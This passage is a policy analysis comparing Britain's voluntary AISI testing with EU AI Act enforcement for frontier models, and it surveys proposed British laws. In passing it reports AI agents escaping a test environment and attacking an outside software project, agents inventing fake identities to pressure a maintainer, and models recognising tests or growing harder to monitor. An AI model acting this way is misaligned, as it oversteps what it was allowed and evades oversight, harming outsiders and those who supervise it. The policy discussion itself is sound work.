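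The incident duty also has limits, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results. These include a death, serious harm to health or property, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that is stopped before it causes such harm may not qualify. In July, for instance, the project's maintainer blocked the malicious code that AISI's agents tried to plant.

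### What the Code of Practice adds

"Up-to-date methods" and "undue delay" can be interpreted in many ways, so the Act allows developers to follow a code of practice that spells out what they should do. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

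Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out in advance which risks it would accept and what it would do as a model approached those limits. It then gives the AI Office a report on each new model by release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, ranging from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

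The Code comes closest to the British system on outside testing. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. These evaluators can be private firms, and they need not pass what they learn to a security agency.

Christoph reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta is the best-known company to refuse. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. The Commission has said that most of the relevant developers have signed.

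The duties behind the Code apply whether or not a company signs it. Meta must still evaluate any model with systemic risk, report serious incidents, and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

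Signing offers fairly weak protection, though. According to the preamble of the Digital Omnibus, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. Official European standards would create that presumption for the duties they cover.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls a first tool of choice. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

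The AI Office's mildest formal power is to demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Christoph points out that it can ask for the source code. A draft of the procedural rules also allowed access to the model's weights and the computers that run it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has ever had that much access.

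The AI Office can then require changes. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Someone working for the Commission must therefore test the model first, which takes time and expertise. A worrying press report or a bad answer to a questionnaire is not enough. The power to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it does not carry this condition, although it too must be "necessary and appropriate".

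A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments to deal with a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle cases this way.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a required measure, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The legal text applies the same maximum to all four violations, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for withholding information or access. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

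The Commission cannot fine a company quickly. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that rushed to launch a model could release several more before it paid anything.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information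 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The Commission did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The developers that received no request may have included OpenAI and Anthropic, since Commission officials had said on 31 July that they were in talks with both about the summer's hacking incidents.

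The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order." He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. But Regnier was describing what the law allows, and the Commission did not announce a recall.

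By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had already volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

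The EU's AI Office put its questions to the developers, which can be fined for withholding an answer or giving a misleading one. In Britain, Chi Onwurah had put questions about OpenAI's incident to Narayan, who had no power under AI law to make the company answer.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers took effect, the AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of them. It had announced no formal evaluation of a model, no compulsory measure and no fine. This pace is not unusually slow for the Commission. Christoph recalls that under the Digital Services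 Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first big case within months but fined nobody in the first year.

### Do the rules cover accidents in the laboratory?

A formal investigation would have to address whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

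The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and that this duty would mean little if nothing that happened in a laboratory counted. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu also supports the Commission's position. It exempts models that a company uses purely internally only if nobody's rights are affected, and it treats models with systemic risk more strictly.

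This argument is stronger for some of the models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, so OpenAI would have had duties under the Act once the model was on the EU market, and could hardly claim that every later test was only research. The Act is harder to apply to the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI said that model was never meant for release.

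### One model under both systems

Suppose an American company trains a new frontier model with 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold. The company has signed the Code of Practice, plans to sell the model in both Britain and the EU, and has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training run will pass 10^25 operations. Before release, it must evaluate the model, look for systemic risks and reduce them. The AI Office can ask about this work but does not routinely run its own tests. Britain requires no notice, but if the company agrees to work with AISI, government specialists may spend weeks trying to break the model's safeguards and tell the company what they find. They get no access to the model if the company declines or the White House asks it to wait.

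A company doesn't need permission from the UK or the EU to release a model. For the EU, it must have its documentation and public summary of training material ready, and under the Code it must also give the AI Office a safety report. If the company's own tests suggested that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the report should cover that. The UK's AISI may find the same risk in its own tests, with more certainty, but it cannot make the company act on it.

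Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in Birmingham and Lyon. Once the company learns of its model's role, it must report the Lyon attack to the AI Office, within two days if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible. The AI Office can demand records, evaluate the model and require stronger safeguards. In Britain, no AI law requires the company to report its model's role, though the hospital may have to report the attack to a regulator under other laws. AISI can investigate if the company helps, and its staff would probably understand the technical side sooner than the AI Office's.

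The company then stops answering questions from either government. The European Commission could fine it up to €600 million and order it to withdraw the model. British ministers could complain in public or appeal to Washington.

| Stage | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | No duty to notify. AISI tests the model if the company agrees | The company notifies the Commission, evaluates the model and reduces its risks. No routine state testing |
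| At release | No approval and no required safety documents | No approval. The company must have its documentation ready, and Code signatories owe a safety report |
| After a serious incident | No AI-specific duty to report. AISI can investigate with the company's help | The company must report it. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model and require changes |
| After a refusal to cooperate | No penalty for refusing AISI | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly an order to withdraw the model |

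Britain has expert state testing, but companies can refuse it. The EU imposes duties on every developer in its market but does not back them with routine state testing. AISI is most useful in the weeks before a launch, when developers can still fix the problems it finds. The AI Office is most useful after something has gone wrong or a company stops cooperating.

### The case for the British system

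AISI knows more about testing than the AI Office does and has far more people to do it, with over 100 technical staff. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, so the gap may be narrowing. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

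Expertise also got Britain better access in the spring. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, whereas the EU asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, since the Commission could not compel companies to give access until August. In the autumn, a fairer test, the two did about equally well. AISI and the EU's ENISA both got access to GPT-6 Astra, and neither got access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The EU's new powers do not seem to have given it earlier access than Britain got through voluntary arrangements, although they may not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Europe.

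A voluntary system is also simple. Britain could change what AISI tests for as soon as next month without amending a law. The EU has to work with a text that its institutions agreed in 2024, and the Digital Omnibus acknowledges that delays to standards and national bodies made the burden of complying "heavier than expected". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes enforcement duties divided among several bodies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about the national contact points they were meant to have by August 2025. That is a serious problem for the rules on systems such as hiring software, but it matters much less for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises their developers directly.

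### The case for the EU system

The EU's rules apply even to developers that don't want to cooperate. Meta refused to sign the Code but has the same legal duties as Anthropic. So does a Chinese company that releases an open model in the EU, if the model has systemic risk. The Commission could not recall downloaded copies, but it could demand documents and fine the company, though it might not be able to collect the fine.

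The Act also covers more kinds of failure than a testing agreement can. If a developer found a serious danger and launched anyway, AISI could only object, while the AI Office could evaluate the model and then require a fix or take it off the market. The AI Office is weaker before release, when it depends heavily on what the developer chooses to look for and how honestly the developer reports the results.

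This worries people who support the Act. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check such claims itself, including how much computing a company had used and how its model had scored. In effect, they were asking for something like AISI. They also urged the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

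Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act down and that a law once admired as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale. This is harsh, since the enforcement powers were only eight weeks old when the article appeared, but enforcement did lack staff.

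A more damaging example came in the summer. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. By then, developers had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year. OpenAI may have believed that the duty didn't cover an accident in a test, and the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to report. A reporting duty needs a clear definition of which incidents count, and a regulator that can penalise companies for not reporting them.

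Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, and by October it was asking the right questions. The UK government may not see the answers, because the Act requires the Commission to keep what developers tell it confidential. The Commission can share such information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, but AISI is not a regulator.

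## What MPs and others want a British law to contain

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan in July, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps the committee saw in British law and recommends ways to close them. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, and Labour members hold seven of its 11 seats, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

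The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but said that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. By then, Mythos 5.1 had shown that a model could be released before AISI saw it. A disagreement about safety may also have gone unaddressed in June, if Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without fixing the weaknesses that AISI had found.

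The MPs presented all this as good for growth. They argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The bottom of that range would be worth less than a third as much. The estimates cover AI as a whole, so they give little indication of how far adoption depends on rules for frontier developers.

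### The ten gaps

The committee began by noting that there is no definition of acceptable harm. Each company currently decides for itself which risks society should accept, and the committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and advised by researchers, to decide instead.

Such a definition is hard to write. Suppose ministers banned the release of any model able to carry out a complete attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. Ministers would have to decide whether three successes in ten were enough for the ban to apply, and whether to treat a release to vetted security teams the same as a release to everyone.

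Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Duties would apply to any model that reached a test result set in advance. Officials would then not have to argue over the standard in the week of a launch, when the company most wants to proceed. But tripwires depend on reliable tests, and models are getting better at recognising tests. AISI's researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison for that reason.

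Three of the gaps concern what outsiders can learn before release. AISI has no statutory power to see a model, no independent body has to verify a company's safety claims, and companies don't have to produce evidence that their models are safe. Parliament could close one of these gaps without closing the others. The EU, for instance, requires developers to assess their models but does not routinely test the models itself.

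A power of access would have helped most in September, at least with Fable 5.1, the version of the model that Anthropic offered to the public. Independent verification would have been more useful in July, when Anthropic's first account of its incidents was too favourable to its own models. Byrne raised a similar problem with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, telling him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. They would see more than a visiting tester does, though they might grow too close to the people they were checking.

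The committee also found too few controls on what companies do with models before release, including training, internal use and containment. This gap matters most for the summer's incidents, because enforceable containment standards might have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype and might also have caught the mistake that put Anthropic's models online.

Internal use is also becoming more important because it can affect every later model. AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. A company could therefore run its most capable model on this work for months before any release gave AISI a reason to look at it.

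Containment rules that applied only to companies would not have covered AISI's own incident. To cover similar incidents, Parliament would have to make the rules binding on AISI too and have another body inspect it.

The committee identified the absence of mandatory incident reporting. Burnham's principles of 30 November also included rapid reporting by developers, although he did not say a law would require it. A British reporting duty would need a different trigger from the EU's, which is based on harm and might not have covered AISI's incident. A rule based on what the model did, such as leaving its test environment or acting against an outsider, would cover that case. It would also produce many more reports to review, some of them trivial.

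Britain also has no power to restrict or halt a deployment. Restricting a model could be more useful than halting it, because a regulator could keep it from the public while letting people who defend networks use it. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos. In June, a regulator with this power could have asked whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses AISI found, and delayed the British launch until Anthropic answered.

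This power would need a clear standard because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. A company would also need reasons, a quick appeal and more notice than the American government gave Anthropic in June.

The remaining gaps are inadequate liability and redress, poor protection for whistleblowers, and weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, mainly those of models that anybody can download.

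Liability rules decide who pays when a model causes harm. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are worse placed to prevent harm. That complaint is fair in the case of a small firm that buys a chatbot, but liability for the July tests would be harder to assign. Anthropic built Mythos 5, while AISI removed its filters and gave it faulty instructions, so a court would have to divide the blame between them.

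Liability can also discourage companies from accepting tests. If AISI warns a developer about a danger and the developer does too little, the warning could later help someone sue for negligence. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a mid-2026 essay by a Labour supporter writing as oliritchie, gives this as one reason voluntary testing may fail as models become more dangerous. Stronger liability would give companies more reason to refuse AISI's tests, so Parliament should be wary of strengthening it while testing remains voluntary.

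*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session on 13 October at which the committee heard from whistleblowers who said they had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. An employee might reveal what a reporting duty would miss, such as an incident the company had decided it didn't have to report. But many of the people who know most about these models work in the United States, where a British employment law would give them little protection.

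### Specific rules or a general duty

Besides specific rules to close each gap, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It said each approach has limits on its own.

The duty to prevent harm would change the most. British employers already have a general duty to protect their workers, which works without a list of every dangerous machine. A general duty is also attractive for frontier AI, which changes faster than factories do. For example, someone drafting a law in 2025 would not have thought to ban agents from inventing fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

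If Narayan was right that best practice would have prevented last summer's incidents, a developer under a general duty would also have had to explain why it had not followed best practice. A court would still need to decide whether the duty applied to tests carried out abroad, and the company might not learn what the law required until it lost a case. Specific rules give companies more certainty in advance.

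Criminal offences for misuse would have made no difference to the July attacks, because nobody at AISI, OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to attack outsiders. The offences would matter more where a criminal deliberately misuses a model, but much of such misuse is already illegal.

### Why AISI should not be the regulator

Giving AISI the new powers would be simple, since it has the staff and already knows the models. The best argument against this is that companies might be less willing to show AISI a half-finished safeguard if it could later fine them for what it found.

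Oliritchie takes this worry seriously and proposes keeping AISI and the regulator as separate bodies, with strict limits on what AISI may tell the regulator. The essay points out that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the competition regulator or Ofcom, and that financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago. It argues that AISI is good at warning of danger, but that Britain also needs ways to limit the harm.

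The plan's weakness is that strict limits on sharing could keep the regulator from learning about serious dangers. If AISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, and the developer decided to launch it anyway, the regulator might not know about the finding. The law would need an exception for severe dangers, but companies would then be guarded about the findings that matter most. Alternatively, the regulator could order its own tests, though this would repeat some of AISI's work.

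A new regulator would also be hard to staff, because it would want the same specialists AISI already loses to companies that pay far more. It could manage with fewer of them if it mainly checked that companies had met their duties and left the difficult experiments to AISI.

### Broader and narrower laws

The human rights committee wants a much broader law. Its 12 members, from both Houses of Parliament, include Baroness Chakrabarti, who asked Narayan in February why Britain had no approval system for AI like the one for medicines. Rijo (2026) details the committee's 20 recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. They include an AI bill that would sort systems by risk, with light rules for uses such as shopping and planning social events. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use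 them, and an independent regulator could take systems off the market.

Developers, suppliers and organisations that use AI would all have duties based on their role and how serious the risk was. The regulator would cover the entire supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The bill would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, because the government can update them faster than an Act.

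The committee would also ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions. It would ban developing very powerful systems, including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, if they risked widespread and very serious harm. The dangers the committee names include the "capacity to evade effective human control". A public consultation would settle the exact list of bans.

The July attacks show how hard that ban would be to apply. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked another company, which looks like evading human control. OpenAI could answer that people detected and stopped them, and that the harm was not widespread. Banning the development of such systems would also require predicting what a model will be able to do before its training is finished. The EU uses computing power as a rough substitute for that prediction, and a British ban would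 probably need something similar.

Prior approval would have had a clearer effect in September. If the regulator had classed Fable 5.1 as high risk, Anthropic would have needed permission to offer it in Britain. But the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and its categories may not fit a general-purpose model whose main danger is its skill at hacking. The same regulator would also have to approve systems used in policing, benefits and employment, so frontier models could wait a long time for a decision.

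A broad law also carries a political risk. Peter Kyle's bill stalled after he added copyright to it, and an Act covering nearly every use of AI would give many more industries a reason to oppose it. But one witness thought Labour's original bill was much too narrow, in evidence UK Parliament published while that bill was still expected. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness feared it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

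Oliritchie proposes a narrower law that would turn the Seoul commitments into legal duties. A regulator would enforce the promises the companies have already made, including to test models before release and to be open with governments about how they do it. The essay compares this to requiring seat belts in cars as well as regulating how people drive. Only the developer can make a model resist attempts to break its safeguards, so it is more efficient to ask a few developers once than thousands of their customers.

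Because the Seoul commitments let each company judge its own risks, this would be the easiest law for companies to accept, but it might change little. A regulator could punish a company that did no testing or ignored its own policy, but not one that refused AISI access, unless Parliament added a duty to grant it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 before release and let outsiders other than AISI test it too. The essay calls for compulsory testing before deployment, so its author would presumably want that duty added.

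Parliament could be blunter and ban the sale in Britain of any frontier model that AISI had not tested. The ban would be simple to enforce, and a company that skipped testing would lose British customers immediately instead of facing a fine years later. On 1 September it would have blocked Fable 5.1 but not affected Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. The ban would not settle what happens if the tests go badly, and a developer could comply by handing over a model two days before launch.

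| Design | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Who decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the business committee's ten gaps | Mainly frontier developers | Training and internal use, release, and incidents | Government sets acceptable risk, accountable to Parliament | Power to restrict or halt deployment, and liability for harm |
| Human rights committee's AI bill | Developers, suppliers and users of AI systems | The level of risk to human rights | A new independent regulator | Refusal of approval, removal from the market and other sanctions |
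| Binding Seoul commitments | The few companies building the most powerful models | Developing and releasing a frontier model | A new regulator, separate from AISI | The regulator; the proposal names no fine |
| Ban on selling untested models | Anyone offering a frontier model in Britain | Offering the model for sale | AISI confirms that it has tested the model | Loss of British sales |

Polls suggest the public would support at least some of this. Oliritchie cites one in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator and another in which 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe. In the most recent poll, 79% of the people most hopeful about AI agreed. Support might be lower if pollsters asked about a law that could delay new models in Britain.

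### Testing the model or the agent

Any of these laws would have to specify whether testers examine the model alone or an agent with its tools. Testing only the model would make the legal definition clear but would miss much of the danger, since what Mythos 5 did in July depended on its internet access.

Testing every agent is impossible because customers choose which tools to connect to a model, such as a calendar or a payment system. A workable law could require the developer to supply the model for testing, both with and without its filters, and with a standard set of tools such as a browser, a command line and somewhere to run code. Companies that gave an agent access to something dangerous would have their own duty to assess that agent.

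The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes agents as "small, specialised pieces of software" that pursue preset objectives, and agentic AI as several agents designed to work together as one system. These descriptions are reasonable as background, and the committee did not offer them as legal wording, but they could cause trouble if a drafter copied them into a law. Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5 falls outside the first description because it is neither small nor specialised. The agents that shared accounts in AISI's tests would fall outside the second, because AISI had set them to work separately.

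The law would also need to define when two products count as the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. If the duty applied to each product, a company could submit the restricted version and not disclose the other. If it applied to the weights, one test would cover both, but the testers would still have to examine each set of safeguards. Developers adjust safeguards until shortly before launch, so the law would have to specify how large a change requires another test. Requiring one for too small a change might discourage a company from making a last-minute fix.

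### Reaching developers outside Britain

US and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described them as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". But a British law could be written to cover foreign firms, as the EU's rules are.

The government seemed to agree in October. It proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a commentary for UnHerd (Smith, 2026). Smith wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their platforms. Byrne's committee had said that month that it would assess the bill's proposed protections against the evidence from its inquiry.

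If Smith's description is right, ministers were already seeking part of what the MPs wanted a month before the MPs reported. But a power to inspect when ministers choose would not require developers to submit every model. Ministers might never use that power against a company whose goodwill AISI needed, and a developer planning a launch would not know whether to expect a test.

Enforcing a law abroad is harder than drafting it, and a company may leave instead of complying. In December, Jonathan Reynolds said a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

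Oliritchie concedes that Britain has limited power over American and Chinese companies, and separates the harms that a national law can keep out from those it can't. Britain can protect its children from a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with them by keeping it off the British market, whatever the United States does. But a British ban wouldn't keep out a pandemic that someone abroad started with a model's help, because the virus would still cross the border.

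Some people conclude from the second case that Britain should avoid regulating so that it can get the best models available, which could at least help find a cure. According to the essay, this works only where defence is easier than attack. An attacker whose virus fails can try again, but a delayed vaccine comes too late for many people. This argument is persuasive for biology, but in cyber security the same model that finds a flaw can help repair it, so losing access would harm Britain more.

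### Models that anybody can download

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the hardest to regulate under every proposed design for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It expected them to become widely used in the British economy.

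A power to halt deployment comes too late once copies of a model are public. The off switches that Berry wants would not help much either, because anyone with a copy can remove them. Safeguards therefore have to come before release, which is why the committee asked for stronger ones when a release is irreversible. A law could require a developer to show how easily someone could remove the model's protections, or to offer the model only on its own servers for some months first, while the developer can still withdraw it.

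These rules could work for a company that does business in Britain. But a Chinese laboratory that posts a free model online may have no British sales to ban or assets from which to collect a fine. Parliament could instead put duties on the British companies that host such a model or build it into their products. It would also have to decide who counts as the developer when somebody alters a downloaded model. If a British firm retrained one to be better at hacking, it would make sense to hold that firm responsible for the result.

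Compulsory access would add little after an open release, since AISI can already test the model. A hospital or a bank could learn from its findings which models to avoid and which new attacks to expect. Criminals would ignore a duty on hosts or product makers, so Britain would still need the stronger cyber defences that Narayan prefers.

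## Why the government rejected compulsory testing in December 2026

Eighteen days after Byrne's committee published its ten gaps, the government rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, which was the most direct way to close one of those gaps. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's position on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026. His reason was that a law might cause Britain to lose access to the models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*.

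Reynolds heads one of the two departments in which Narayan serves, so his answer is directly relevant to the signal Narayan gave in August. By December, Narayan's account of what testing could do had also changed.

### Narayan's autumn

In his reply to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan kept every option open. Byrne had apparently also asked about a letter to cabinet colleagues on AI regulation. Narayan said he had not sent such a letter the week before, but had written an article for The Times setting out the government's approach.

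Five days later, Fortune published an interview with him from Labour's annual conference. Stan reported him as saying that the risks had grown, "so testing is good but clearly insufficient". That came close to the condition in Reuters' summary of his August position, but he still did not call for regulation and instead wanted countries to harden their defences.

There is some logic in this, because if tests miss dangers, a law that requires more of them will miss many of the same dangers. But it fits oddly with the government's August signal that it might regulate if voluntary testing failed. The worse testing performs, the easier it becomes for ministers to argue that a testing law would be a waste of effort.

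Fortune asked Narayan about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and who wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan said such worries deserved to be taken seriously, though he thought predicting extinction required some severe leaps of logic. He was more concerned about hacking, help with biochemical weapons, and models that went beyond what people had asked them to do. On that last concern, according to Breese, reports were accumulating of agents built by American companies attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

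At the same conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people and might escape their control. He cited copyright and Britain's lack of the energy and data centres to build it. He also gave copyright as a reason not to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

An electricity shortage is not a ban, and governments usually try to end such shortages. The copyright argument is also weak. John Buyers, the lawyer who thought Narayan had overstated the law, explained that training is lawful if the developer owns or has licensed the material, so the main obstacle is cost.

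Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training happened in Britain. Narayan's supposed ban could likewise do little about a frontier model trained abroad.

On 12 October he set out a fuller programme in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Although he wrote that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology, the statement described how ministers had spent several weeks asking for voluntary access, at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now testing the newest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

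The White House had reportedly dropped its September request by then, so the talks may well have helped. They also suggest that a voluntary arrangement can take a lot of effort to repair after a foreign government interferes with it.

Most of the statement was about defence. Officials had used AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and Narayan extended the work. Officials would also plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. Narayan promised to look at how organisations could report "near misses", which could cover incidents that the EU's harm-based definition may leave out.

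### Burnham's alternative to a British law

On 30 November Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He told them that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He also had AISI publish its letter to him on the growing risks, which described companies using AI to build their next models.

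A test shortly before release, whether voluntary or compulsory, would come too late for much of this danger.

Burnham's answer was an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain would try to reach during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. He proposed four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about them.
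- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks address matters that Byrne's committee wants covered by British law. But all four guardrails are still aims, and the announcement leaves open whether the experts would see a model before its release, who would choose them, and what would happen to a developer that turned them away. AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those details might settle some of these questions.

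American consent is the main difficulty. Stan cites reports that Washington wants other G20 governments to stay "hands off" and write no new global rules for AI. Donald Trump argues that China would gain if American laboratories slowed down. The G20 works by consensus and cannot punish members that break their agreements. A compact that Washington would sign in 2027 might therefore require little more than American companies already do.

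Burnham kept the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks finished, Business Quarter reported. He also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, though they could refuse it.

The prime minister announced a new AI Cabinet committee, which he would chair. The abolition of DSIT had spread AI policy across several departments. The committee would have no power over developers, but under his leadership it could help settle disputes between those departments, including any about a bill.

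The recent Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review. The money is for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not divide it between these purposes, so it does not show how much AISI will get.

### What the cyber bill would require

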